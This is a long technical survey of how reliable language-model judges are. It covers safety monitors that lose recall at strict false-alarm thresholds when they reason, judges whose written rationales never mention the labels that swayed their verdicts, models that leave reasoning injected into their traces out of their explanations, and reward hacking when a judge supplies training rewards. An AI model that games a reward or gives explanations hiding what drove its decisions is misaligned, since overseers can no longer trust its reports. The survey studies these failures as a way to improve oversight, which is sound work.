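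Reasoning lowered average recall at this setting for every model on both tasks, by about 1 to 26 percentage points. The headline result, 13.8% with reasoning against 40.0% without, is the largest gap and isn't typical.

The gain in accuracy is less general than Chegini and colleagues suggest. Reasoning clearly helped models detect hallucinations, a task that requires checking an answer against a text. On safety, the fine-tuned classifier gained almost 4 points, but most of the other models rose or fell by a point or two.

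### What happens to 100,000 outputs

Suppose a service produces 100,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful. At a 1% false-positive rate, the fine-tuned safety classifier wrongly flags about 990 of the 99,000 harmless outputs, with or without reasoning. It catches 400 of the harmful ones without reasoning and 138 with it. Reviewers would therefore read about 3.5 flagged outputs for each harmful one they found without reasoning, and about 8 with it.

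The gap depends on how many false alarms the service can afford:

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Harmful outputs caught, no reasoning | Harmful outputs caught, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99 | 198 | 37 |
| 1% | 990 | 400 | 138 |
| 3% | 2,970 | 548 | 322 |
| 5% | 4,950 | 626 | 460 |

An engineer who used the reasoning classifier's printed verdicts would catch 769 harmful outputs but also get about 15,000 false alarms, because the classifier's false-positive rate at that default threshold is 15.3%.

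The numbers might be quite different in a real service. Chegini and colleagues measured recall separately on each of nine test sets, which amounts to setting a new threshold for each, while a service usually has one threshold for all its traffic. Harmless examples in a safety benchmark are also often chosen to look suspicious. And if a small test set has 300 harmless examples, a 1% limit allows only three false alarms, so one unlucky case can change the recall considerably.

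### Confident mistakes

Extreme probabilities do not by themselves reduce recall at a fixed false-positive rate, which depends only on the order of the outputs, according to *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026). If reasoning turned every 70% into 95% and every 80% into 98%, the order would stay the same, and the engineer could raise the threshold to compensate.

Reasoning can cause problems when it gives false alarms scores as high as correct ones. Suppose a monitor's reasoning wrongly concludes that 30 of 1,000 harmless outputs are harmful and gives each of them about 99%. A 1% limit allows only ten false alarms, so the threshold has to be above the scores of 20 of the 30. Most of the harmful outputs also score about 99%, so tiny differences in score determine which of them stay above the threshold. Without reasoning, the monitor might make more mistakes but score most of them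 around 60%, so a threshold of 80% would exclude them.

The score distributions from Chegini and colleagues fit this account. With reasoning, most of the fine-tuned classifier's scores were below 10% or above 90%, including those for cases it got wrong. Without reasoning, more scores were between 30% and 70%.

They also stopped the model after each token of its reasoning and measured the probability of "unsafe". In one example, a harmless prompt started at 9% and reached 99% by the end. The average over all false alarms rose in the same way. Some of that rise is guaranteed because they selected cases that ended in a false alarm, so any that started low had to go up. The selection doesn't explain why the probability ended close to 100% instead of just above 50%.

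Reasoning corrects many of a judge's mistakes but makes the judge more confident in those that remain. When the ordinary Llama 3 8B answered directly, it flagged 1,095 safe examples as unsafe. When it reasoned first, it cleared 705 of these but added 63 new false alarms, leaving 453. Its average accuracy on safety still fell by about 2 points, so it presumably also cleared many unsafe examples.

Na's results suggest that reasoning has even less effect in guards (small monitors that screen prompts and responses) trained to write it. When he had such a guard write its reasoning several times, the majority verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs. A simple classifier trained on the guard's internal state also gave nearly the same reading early in the reasoning as at the end. These results are compatible with the rising probabilities, because the guard may favour "harmful" from the start but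 give it a probability near 1 only as it writes.

In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) found similarly low recall in a reasoning guard with about a billion parameters. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 10.1% of harmful cases, while a smaller classifier that gives only a label caught 44.8%. In a guard that reads images as well as text, 99.8% of scores were zero or one. These results support Chegini and colleagues but don't isolate the cause, because the guards without reasoning had a different design and starting model. Na did make a controlled comparison on one Llama model, but only of F1 scores. The version trained to reason and the version trained to give only labels both scored 81.4.

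Rounding might cause some of the collapse. If the software stores 0.9999 and 0.99999 as the same number, it creates a tie that wasn't there. Recording the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), avoids this by keeping very high probabilities apart. Chegini and colleagues plotted their scores on this scale and still saw more safe examples with very high scores when QwQ-32B reasoned, so rounding can't be the whole explanation.

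Judges that skip the reasoning can also be poorly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard, which classifies directly, was among the best at separating safe from unsafe text but was often wrong with more than 90% confidence. If a judge is well calibrated, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right. An alarm threshold depends on the judge ranking unsafe text above safe text, but a person who reads "80% harmful" on a dashboard needs that figure to be well calibrated.

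### Asking the judge how sure it is

An engineer who can't see token probabilities can ask the judge to state its confidence as a number. Chegini and colleagues tried this with QwQ-32B on the safety tests, using the same prompt for both kinds of score. Average recall at a 1% false-positive rate was:

| Source of the score | No reasoning (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 30.6 | 16.8 |
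| Stated confidence | 10.0 | 15.5 |

Without reasoning, stated confidence was much worse, and on five of the nine test sets it caught nothing. This can happen even when the scores are roughly in the right order, because judges tend to state a few round numbers. If 3% of harmless outputs get the highest number the judge uses, any threshold that flags those outputs exceeds the 1% limit on false alarms, and any higher threshold flags nothing.

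When the judge reasons, token probabilities lose most of their advantage over stated confidence. The two methods were nearly equal on average, and stated confidence did better on three test sets. On the OpenAI Moderation set, stated confidence caught 29.0%, against 6.7% for token probabilities.

The prompt may have put stated confidence at a disadvantage. It defined the number as confidence that the classification is correct, but one of its examples labelled a text "Unsafe" with a confidence of 15. With only two labels, a model that is 15% sure of "Unsafe" should have answered "Safe". Prompt wording matters for token probabilities too, since QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning was 16.8% with this prompt and 8.1% with the main experiment's prompt.

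*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* reaches the opposite conclusion about stated confidence. On 490 pairs of answers, it compared a judge's stated probability that answer A was better with the judge's token probabilities. The stated probabilities were off by an average of 12 percentage points and the token probabilities by 27. When the token probabilities for A averaged 98%, A was better only 61% of the time, compared with 76% of the time when the stated probabilities averaged 88%.

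But that test measured calibration, whereas Chegini and colleagues measured recall. A judge that only states 60%, 75% or 90% may be well calibrated and still give scores too coarse for a strict threshold. A developer could reasonably use stated probabilities to send doubtful comparisons to a person, but would need finer scores to get exactly 1% false alarms.

More thinking doesn't reliably make a model better at assessing confidence. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) tested how well Gemini 2.5 Flash could predict experts' confidence in published scientific statements. On climate statements, its accuracy rose from 41.7% without thinking to 45.0% with a budget of 64 to 192 tokens, but fell back to 41.7% at the maximum budget of 24,576. On statements from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, accuracy dropped from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as thinking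 began and stayed below its original level. This is only indirect evidence about judges, because predicting an expert's confidence differs from reporting one's own.

### Combining scores

The simplest remedy is to run the monitor with and without reasoning and average the two scores. A false alarm that scores 99% with reasoning and 30% without averages about 65%, which is lower than a real alarm that scores high both times. Chegini and colleagues tried this with equal weights. On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, QwQ-32B's recall at the 1% setting was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with reasoning and 79.2% with the averaged scores.

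They conclude that the combination consistently matches or beats the better of the two modes. Their results for ordinary models on safety are a little more mixed:

| Model | Recall, no reasoning (%) | Recall, reasoning (%) | Recall, combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 21.7 | 3.5 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.8 | 29.5 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.5 | 21.7 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32.6 | 30.4 | 33.9 |
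| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.1 | 24.1 | 33.0 |

The combination was at most about 3 points behind the better mode, and its accuracy was either within a point of the better mode's or higher. It takes only slightly more computation than reasoning alone, because the quick verdict adds one short pass.

Changing the prompt also recovered some recall. Instructing QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its recall with reasoning on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, from 21.5% to 40.1%. The model still did better without reasoning.

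Neither remedy recovers the uncertainty that comes from which reasoning the judge happens to produce. The judge has to reason about the same case several times to reveal it. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, did this with judges that choose between two answers or declare a tie. They counted votes because the verdict probabilities after each reasoning trace were so extreme that weighting the votes by them added little. A majority vote treats 5 to 4 the same as 9 to 0, whereas their method uses the margin and the number of ties, and learns from a small labelled set how much each should count. It made smaller errors than majority voting, and picked the right answer more often, on translation and on a benchmark for reward models.

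The labelled set is necessary because raw vote shares depend heavily on the prompt, so a 60% share of the votes can't be treated as a 60% probability. On 336 pairs of translations that people had called ties, Gemini 2.5 Flash declared a tie 12.4% of the time with one prompt and 37.6% with a slightly different one.

Voting may help a safety monitor less. If repeated reasoning leads a guard to the same verdict about 95% of the time, most of its mistakes will be unanimous, and voting can't correct those. Votes are also coarse. Five traces allow only six possible scores, which causes the same problem at a strict threshold as round-number scores do. Dadkhahi and colleagues measured errors and accuracy, not recall at a low false-positive rate, so their results don't show whether voting would restore the lost alarms.

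Developers with access to a model's internal state have another option. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trains a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to estimate from a reasoning judge's internal state how likely its verdict is to be right. The probe's estimates were better calibrated than stated confidence or repeated runs, and took far less computation than repeated runs. Developers can't use a probe on a model they can reach only through a company's interface. Some of Anthropic's newest models also don't let developers turn reasoning off, which leaves repeated runs and stated confidence.

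### When reasoning still helps at a strict threshold

Jayarao and colleagues found that thinking made judges considerably more accurate. This conflicts with these results mostly because the studies measured different things. Jayarao and colleagues counted correct choices, and a correct choice counts the same at 51% probability as at 99%. Narrowing the distribution therefore does not lower that count, though it does matter when an engineer reads the mean score or sets a threshold.

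The type of reasoning also differs, since Wang and colleagues prompted their judges to reason, while Jayarao and colleagues used a trained thinking mode. The trained mode is probably better at finding errors, which may explain why reasoning often hurt Wang and colleagues' judges. It doesn't explain the lost recall, because QwQ-32B and K2-Think lost more than 20 points on safety even though they are trained to reason.

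The task probably matters more. These are QwQ-32B's results on the six sets of hallucination tests, with the figure without reasoning first and the figure with reasoning second:

| Test set | Accuracy (%) | Recall at 1% false positives (%) | Recall at 5% false positives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CovidQA | 85.1 → 94.8 | 26.6 → 70.6 | 69.8 → 94.4 |
| FinanceBench | 60.2 → 89.5 | 10.2 → 15.8 | 19.0 → 53.4 |
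| DROP | 54.7 → 80.4 | 7.0 → 6.4 | 11.2 → 18.0 |
| HaluEval | 84.8 → 86.1 | 66.2 → 45.9 | 77.0 → 77.5 |
| RAGTruth | 83.6 → 77.8 | 14.4 → 10.6 | 32.5 → 30.6 |
| PubMedQA | 89.6 → 83.7 | 54.0 → 23.6 | 78.2 → 61.6 |

Reasoning raised accuracy by 10 to 29 points on the first three sets. Recall at the strict setting rose on two of them and barely changed on DROP, whose questions require steps such as counting or arithmetic over a passage. On the other three sets, reasoning added little accuracy or reduced it, and recall fell, sharply on HaluEval and PubMedQA. The average shows a loss because HaluEval has most of the weight in it.

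Reasoning therefore seems to help, despite its overconfidence, when it removes enough mistakes. On CovidQA, QwQ-32B wrongly flagged only 2.4% of faithful answers at the default threshold, so few confident mistakes were left to score as high as the correct alarms. On PubMedQA it wrongly flagged 27.6%. An engineer can check this before choosing a mode by running the reasoning monitor on harmless examples and counting its false alarms. If the false-alarm rate is already close to the allowed limit, the strict threshold will reduce recall only slightly. If it is ten times the limit, most of those mistakes will probably score as high as the harmful outputs.

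## What fixed fields and written rationales let an auditor check

People who call a judge "auditable" may mean that an auditor can count its verdicts, compare them between versions of a model and rerun the judge to see whether it agrees with itself. A fixed verdict field helps with all of these checks. They may instead mean that an auditor can find out why the judge gave a particular verdict, and for that developers usually rely on the written rationale. A judge can have either property without the other, because verdict labels alone contain no reasons and even a persuasive rationale may omit whatever influenced the verdict.

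### Verdicts the software can't read

Many verdicts can be missing when judges answer in free text. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable*, two judges compared answers to 80 prompts, ten times each, and had to give their verdict as "A", "B" or "tie". Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always gave a readable verdict, but about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses had none.

Those responses hit the 4,096-token limit before they reached the verdict. An explanation for this prompt normally takes a few hundred tokens, so the study attributes the overruns to repetition loops, in which a model writes the same passage again and again. The judge also had the smallest thinking budget Gemini accepts, and a normal budget would probably have prevented most of the loops. The 24% is therefore a poor estimate of how often Gemini fails with its default settings.

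A schema with the explanation before the verdict almost eliminated the failures, and at least 99.8% of verdicts in the main experiment were valid. The reason isn't obvious, since a model can also loop inside an explanation field until it runs out of tokens. Perhaps the schema made the model less likely to start looping.

Biskupski and Kleber tested format compliance before accuracy. They had 37 models grade 15 answers and kept only those that returned valid JSON, with or without text around it, at least 90% of the time. Seven models failed this test, nearly all with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer.

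The 15 answers contained nothing offensive, so the test couldn't reveal the failures that came later. Most of the 12 judges that reached the final stage used the right format about 99% of the time. But when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the judges with up to 32 billion parameters commonly used the right format only 74 to 85% of the time on jailbreak cases, which record attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes refused to grade harmful material. Several judges that had to choose between "similar" and "not_similar" answered "somewhat_similar" instead. An engineer who checks the format only on harmless examples could miss failures on the harmful material that a safety judge is meant to grade.

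Sometimes the judge's output is fine but the parser misreads it. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a parser that searched for "CORRECT" before it searched for "INCORRECT". The longer word contains the shorter one, so the parser counted every "INCORRECT" as "CORRECT", and a model with 1.5 billion parameters appeared to have got no trivia questions wrong. The researchers knew this was impossible because they had read some of its wrong answers, but they could easily have missed a parser that misread one verdict in twenty. Matching a fixed field against a short list of exact values avoids this kind of bug.

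### Dropping the missing verdicts

Researchers often leave unreadable verdicts out of their results. This only makes the sample smaller if the failures are random, but it makes the judge seem more accurate than it is if hard cases produce unreadable verdicts more often.

Suppose a judge grades 800 easy cases with 95% accuracy and 200 hard ones with 60% accuracy. It gets 760 + 120 = 880 right, or 88%. Suppose also that the software can't read the judge's verdicts on half of the hard cases. If the researcher drops those cases, the judge has 760 + 60 = 820 right out of 900, or 91%. It would rank above an equally accurate judge that always kept to the format.

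In *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026), judges graded answers about medicines from a system with two modes, called graph and linear. They gave unreadable verdicts on 47 to 50% of the graph answers and 30 to 35% of the linear ones. Graph did better when the researchers dropped the unreadable verdicts, and linear did better when they counted each one as a "No". Neither rule is clearly right, since an unreadable verdict is not a "No" and the dropped answers may have differed from the rest.

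Even a small share of missing verdicts can matter when the effect under study is small. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a judge's earlier answers in a conversation influence its next one. Twelve models gave yes-or-no verdicts on code, forum comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after a run of answers that were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". The earlier answers shifted the chance of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, an effect of 0.17 standard deviations. But the parser couldn't read 7.09% of the responses, most of them from two models. In the worst cases, those missing verdicts would make the effect as small as 0.03 or as large as 0.32, though Temkit expects the true value to be closer to 0.17.

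Missing verdicts often do little harm. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), 5.8% of 52,500 judgments had no readable verdict, and the rate was 23% for the smallest model. The researchers recalculated each judge's error rate with the missing verdicts counted as positive, counted as negative, or left out. The choice changed the error rate by less than 2 percentage points for five of the seven judges, and by at most 6.1 points for the other two.

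That recalculation takes almost no effort, so there is little excuse for skipping it. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) uses another simple check, comparing unreadable outputs with and without the influence it was testing. Fewer than 3% of its judges' outputs were unreadable, and the types of failure were about equally common in both conditions, so dropping those outputs should not have biased the comparison much. *JudgeSense* (2026) records valid verdicts, refusals and malformed outputs separately. When some judges refuse cases, it also compares the judges on only the cases that all of them answered, which would remove the unfair three-point advantage in the example above.

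### From a missing verdict to a wrong one

A schema fills these gaps by making the judge choose. In the example, the 100 missing verdicts on hard cases become 60 right ones and 40 wrong ones, if the judge is as accurate on them as on the other hard cases. This helps a researcher, because the measured accuracy is now the true 88%. But a live system now has 40 wrong verdicts that look like all the others, instead of 100 visible failures it could have retried or sent to a person. More of the forced verdicts could be wrong if the judge would otherwise have refused the case or got stuck in a loop, because its verdict may then be little better than a guess.

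Failures can also be informative. When judges invented the label "somewhat_similar", they showed Biskupski and Kleber that two labels might not be enough for the task. A schema that allowed only two labels would have hidden this, much as judges without a "conflicting" option picked a side when the evidence conflicted. An engineer can keep some of this information by allowing a "cannot judge" label and logging refusals and responses that reach the token limit.

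Checking that a judge's JSON is valid doesn't show whether its content is useful. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found judges that returned valid JSON with nothing useful in it. This happened so often in some combinations of model, language and prompt that the judge was effectively unusable.

The verdict field can also contradict the text around it. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) had models analyse code for security flaws and end with a verdict line. Three other models read each full analysis. They agreed with the verdict line at least 96.8% of the time for a typical model, but only 63 to 66% of the time for a version of gpt-oss-20b with its tendency to refuse removed. That version's verdict line was "vulnerable" for both pieces of code in 99% of pairs. A system that stored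 only the verdicts would have lost the analyses that contradicted them.

### Rerunning the same judge

Fixing the format doesn't make a judge repeatable. In the main experiment of *Pinned and Still Unstable*, four judges made each comparison ten times, with the same model version, a required schema and a temperature of zero (the setting that removes deliberate randomness). Ten runs make 45 pairs of runs, and the flip rate is the share of those pairs in which the verdicts differ. If nine runs choose A and one chooses B, 9 of the 45 pairs differ, or 20%. An even split gives 25 of 45, or 56%. The averages over all comparisons on two benchmarks were:

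| Judge | Flip rate on Arena-Hard (%) | Flip rate on AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57 | Run not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94 | 5.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16 | 9.71 |

Most comparisons got the same verdict on every run. Gemini's verdict changed at least once in 12.5% of its Arena-Hard comparisons, and among those, two runs of the same comparison disagreed about 40% of the time. The cause may be how cloud servers group requests and round numbers, but the study didn't isolate it. An auditor who reruns one disputed case and gets a different verdict may therefore have found a close case rather than a false record.

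Much of this noise averages out over hundreds of prompts. Gemini put the same five models at the top in all ten runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less consistent, and its top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least half of the pairs of runs. Switching judges could change the rankings more than rerunning the same judge. Of 15 expected rankings between two models, 12 held in every Gemini run, but only 8 held in every run of every judge that tested them.

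A low flip rate doesn't make a judge accurate. It is also unclear whether the schema changed the amount of noise, because the pilots with free-text verdicts compared different pairs of models. Biskupski and Kleber requested JSON without enforcing it, and each of their 12 judges was still at least 95.5% consistent across five runs.

### Swapping an irrelevant label

A researcher can test whether rationales give the real reasons for verdicts by deliberately introducing something that might influence the judge. The researcher attaches a label to each of two answers, such as "written in 2025" and "written in 1950", and records which answer the judge prefers. The researcher then swaps the labels and asks again. If the judge now systematically prefers the other answer, the labels must be responsible, because the answers themselves haven't changed. The researcher then counts how often the rationales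 mention the labels.

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models judged 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. On ELI5, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the second was labelled 1950, but only 42% of the time when the labels were swapped, a shift of 30 percentage points. Gemini shifted by 16 points. On the stories, labels for human and AI authorship shifted Gemini's choices by 22 points and GPT-4o's by 16, both towards the story labelled as human-written.

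Not one rationale mentioned a label. The judges credited qualities such as clarity, fluency or completeness instead.

The shift is a net figure. If 35 verdicts move towards the newer label and 5 move away, the shift is 30 points, although 40 verdicts changed. With 100 pairs, chance could easily produce a shift of 4 or 5 points, but not one of 30. The date of a factual answer can be relevant, because an explanation from 1950 could well be out of date. That gives a judge that discounts an answer for its age all the more reason to mention the age.

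Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows the story results for the year and education labels. The shifts are towards the story labelled 2025 and the story whose author was labelled as educated.

| Judge | Shift for date (points) | Rationales mentioning date (%) | Shift for education (points) | Rationales mentioning education (%) |
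|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0 | 35 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5 | 74 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0 | 65 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0 | 46 | 5.5 |

Gender labels had little effect, and no rationale mentioned them. On the ELI5 answers, two of the judges mentioned labels far more often. Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of its rationales and education in 58%, while Qwen mentioned them in 57% and 76%. Both judges' verdicts still shifted by more than 30 points in response to the date, so mentioning it didn't remove its influence.

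Those two judges also mentioned the author's ethnicity on ELI5, Gemma in 25% of rationales and Qwen in 46%, although their verdicts barely changed. An auditor who searched rationales for signs of bias would therefore have missed Claude 3 Haiku's preference for recent stories and might have accused Qwen of a racial preference that its verdicts don't show. An auditor who swapped the labels and counted the verdicts would have judged both cases correctly. These judges are old, and the rates may be quite different for the newest models.

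### Reasons written before and after the verdict

Both experiments required JSON with the chosen answer first and the reason second, so the reasons could not have caused the choices. A reason written second can still be true, because the label is in the prompt and the judge can mention it. But the results can't show what these judges would have written if they had reasoned first.

Text that comes before an answer can change it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. More than 99% of the lists contained the expected name, such as Einstein for the scientists. When the researchers inserted a sentence into the reasoning trace telling the model to leave that name out, it appeared in only 7 to 44% of lists, depending on the model and the wording.

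When Hao and colleagues asked the models why the name was missing, the models disclosed the inserted reason 1 to 18% of the time if it was a hatred of humans. With a more respectable reason, the rate ranged from 14% for Qwen3 8B to 71% for Qwen3 235B. These models were making lists rather than judging, and the researchers had written part of their reasoning for them. Still, the reasoning did determine the answer here, and the explanation afterwards usually left it out.

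A rationale written before the verdict can still be unfaithful. Suppose a judge sees an answer labelled "2025", lists its strengths because of that label and then chooses it. The list may have produced the verdict, and every item on it may be true, but the judge would have listed the other answer's strengths if the labels had been swapped. The rationale omits the label's influence. The judge may also settle on a verdict before writing anything, as Na's tests of safety guards suggest, and then the reasoning makes no difference.

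*Faithful or Fabricated?* tests for such rationalization by changing the labels on summaries. Five judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared two summaries of the same document. In most of the tests, the same language model had written both, so they differed little in quality. The prompt either gave no labels, attributed summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to older software, swapped those two labels, or used meaningless ones.

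The presence of any label seems to have affected the judges' choices more than its content. Without labels, Gemma 2 9B chose summary 1 in 540 of 1,000 comparisons. It chose summary 1 in all 1,000 with the original labels, 800 with reversed labels and 960 with meaningless labels. A judge that followed the labels' meaning should have switched to summary 2 when they were reversed, although the study treats these results as evidence that judges follow labels. Four of the five judges moved towards summary 1 whichever labels were used.

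The study also measured how much the explanations changed when the verdict stayed the same. It reports a distance of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1 and concludes that the judges substantially rewrote their reasons. But under the study's formula, distances that large mean the numerical representations of the two explanations point in broadly opposite directions. That would be very odd for two short paragraphs about the same summaries, so this result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

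In another test, the judges gave a verdict under reversed labels and then learned the original labels. With the ordinary prompt, they changed their verdicts 76 to 85% of the time. When they had to write notes with quotations from the texts and score the summaries from those notes alone, they changed their verdicts only 5 to 22% of the time. But with this procedure they also declined to pick a winner in more than 80% of comparisons, so they had few preferences to revise.

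A third prompt told the judges to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. It made almost no difference, and the judges still changed their verdicts 76 to 82% of the time. Its JSON format still put the verdict before the explanation, so the judges may never have written out the assessment before deciding.

### Errors that a rationale can expose

An unfaithful rationale can still be useful. Suppose a judge marks the bakery solution "correct" because of its neat layout, but gives the reason "168 − 94 is 84, so step 2 holds". An auditor who redoes the subtraction gets 74 and can see that the verdict is wrong, without knowing the judge's real reason. If the judge had written only "correct", the auditor would have had to check the whole solution.

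This works best when the rationale contains something a reader or a program can verify, such as a calculation or a quotation. Software can search a document for a quoted sentence, but it can do little to verify a reason like "the answer is clearer and more complete", which is the kind the judges in the label experiments gave. The rationales in *PRIMEAPE* likewise did little to expose questionable verdicts.

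A rationale that contradicts its verdict is a warning sign. When Biskupski and Kleber audited explanations from three judges, they rated up to 98% of those from GPT-4o and QwQ as high quality, but only 80 to 86% of those from Qwen2.5 7B. The smaller judge's explanations often didn't match its verdicts or were too general to be useful. An engineer could send such cases to a person for review without knowing what caused the verdict.

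### What rationales do to the people who read them

Readers may miss a mistake in a rationale, and a good explanation may persuade them that a wrong verdict is right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes earlier experiments in which explanations made people rely more on an AI system's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by having people check facts in AI-written sentences. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) focuses on 280 sentences for which an AI fact-checker had low confidence. The AI judged 60.5% of them correctly, while people working alone averaged 69.3%. Different groups of people then saw different parts of the AI's work.

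People who saw only the AI's search results and selected quotations were 79.3% accurate where its verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided people. Where the verdict was wrong, they were 64.0% accurate, compared with 61.5%, a difference small enough to be chance. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts reached about 85% where it was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people where it was wrong. People who saw only the overall verdict also did worse on those cases, but that drop could have been chance. The reasoning therefore seems to have made the wrong verdicts more convincing, or at least no easier to catch.

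In a later round, when the raters had become better at the task, the quotations no longer helped. Showing the raters everything, including the AI's confidence, made them less accurate than when they worked alone.

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) found that seeing a model's working didn't help people judge its maths answers. Nineteen students judged whether answers to competition problems were right. They were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the working. The difference was about four ratings out of 152, so it shows only that the working didn't help much. Language models that judged without reasoning improved from 55.0% to 84.8% when they saw the working. But the researchers chose half of the test cases because such judges got them wrong from the answer alone, so part of that gain came from how the cases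 were selected.

Training may also make errors harder to catch from a model's explanations. Zhu and colleagues looked at wrong answers that model raters had accepted without seeing any working. When the raters saw working from an early version of Tulu 3.1 8B, they caught 71.7% of these errors. They caught 60.2% when the working came from the model after it had trained on people's preferences between answers.

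Explanations did help on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw only an AI's predicted answer scored 48.5%, and those who also saw a language model's explanation scored 72.5%. The second group also overcame wrong predictions more often, but still less than half the time. Explanations may have worked better here because an LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument, while a fact-checker has to look elsewhere.

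Another option is to show reviewers more than one answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people a model's top two answers to questions it was unsure about. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and didn't change significantly where it was wrong.

Using a second model as the reviewer doesn't avoid the problem. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges on answers to questions about images. The judges accepted 36 to 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" once those answers came with a plausible explanation. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points on average, which understates the effect, because the share of wrong answers that the judges rejected fell by 12.5 to 13.8 points.

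Biskupski and Kleber had judges review their own verdicts and explanations in a second call, and nearly every combination of model and prompt got worse. A reviewer that sees the original evidence but not the first judge's rationale would at least avoid being influenced by it, though it would have to judge the case from scratch.

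## What happens when the judge supplies the training reward

A judge that does well on a benchmark can still be a poor source of training rewards. The benchmark's answers are fixed, but training keeps changing the model to produce answers that the judge grades more highly, so any kind of answer the judge overrates tends to become more common.

### How training finds a judge's mistakes

Researchers use the word policy for the model that learns from the rewards. In GRPO, a common training method, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt and the reward model scores each one. The software then works out how far each score r lies above or below the average for the group:

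A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. Suppose the policy writes four answers. The judge correctly gives three decent ones a 6 and mistakenly gives a bad one a 9. Subtracting the mean of 6.75 and dividing by the standard deviation of 1.30 gives an A of −0.58 for each decent answer and +1.73 for the bad one. Training therefore makes the bad answer more likely and the decent ones less likely.

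When the judge mistakenly gives a high reward to one kind of answer, the policy learns to write that kind more often, which gives the judge more chances to repeat the mistake. A benchmark of 1,000 answers might contain one such case, lowering the judge's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. By the end of training, nearly every answer could be of that kind. Researchers call this reward hacking, and the usual sign is that the reward keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls.

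### From one number to written reasoning

The traditional reward model writes no text at all. Developers take a language model, replace the part that chooses the next token with one that outputs a number, and train it on pairs of answers in which people preferred one. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, give the standard training loss for a prompt x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂:

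loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The function σ turns the difference between the two scores into a number between 0 and 1, so the loss is small when the preferred answer scores much higher. (This is Chenglong Wang, not the Wang of the earlier work on judges' score distributions.)

A generative reward model can still generate text. It outputs a label such as "A" or "B", with or without reasoning first, and the software can use the label's probability as the reward.

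Wang and colleagues trained one-number and generative reward models on the same 40,500 human preferences, then used those reward models to train Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how often Llama's answers then beat reference answers on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark on which another language model picks the winner. Before this training, Llama won 27.4% of the time.

| Reward | Wins with a 3B reward model (%) | Wins with an 8B reward model (%) |
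|---|---|---|
| One number | 30.5 | 33.2 |
| Verdict probability, no reasoning | 32.4 | 35.1 |
| Verdict probability after reasoning | 31.4 | 35.8 |
| Wins against fixed reference answers, after reasoning | 35.8 | 39.4 |

Removing the reasoning raised the result by about a point for one model size and lowered it by about a point for the other. A likely reason is that reasoning pushes verdict probabilities towards 0 or 1. In a reasoning reward model that scored single answers, 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9. If a good answer and an excellent one both get 0.99, the policy gets little or no extra reward for the excellent one.

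The method in the last row avoids this by comparing each answer with several fixed ones and counting the wins. Averaging the probabilities from the same number of judgments gave only 30.1% with the 3B model, so the gain doesn't come just from making more judgments. But Wang and colleagues didn't try counting wins with a verdict-only reward model, so the method might work just as well without reasoning.

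### Reward models trained to reason

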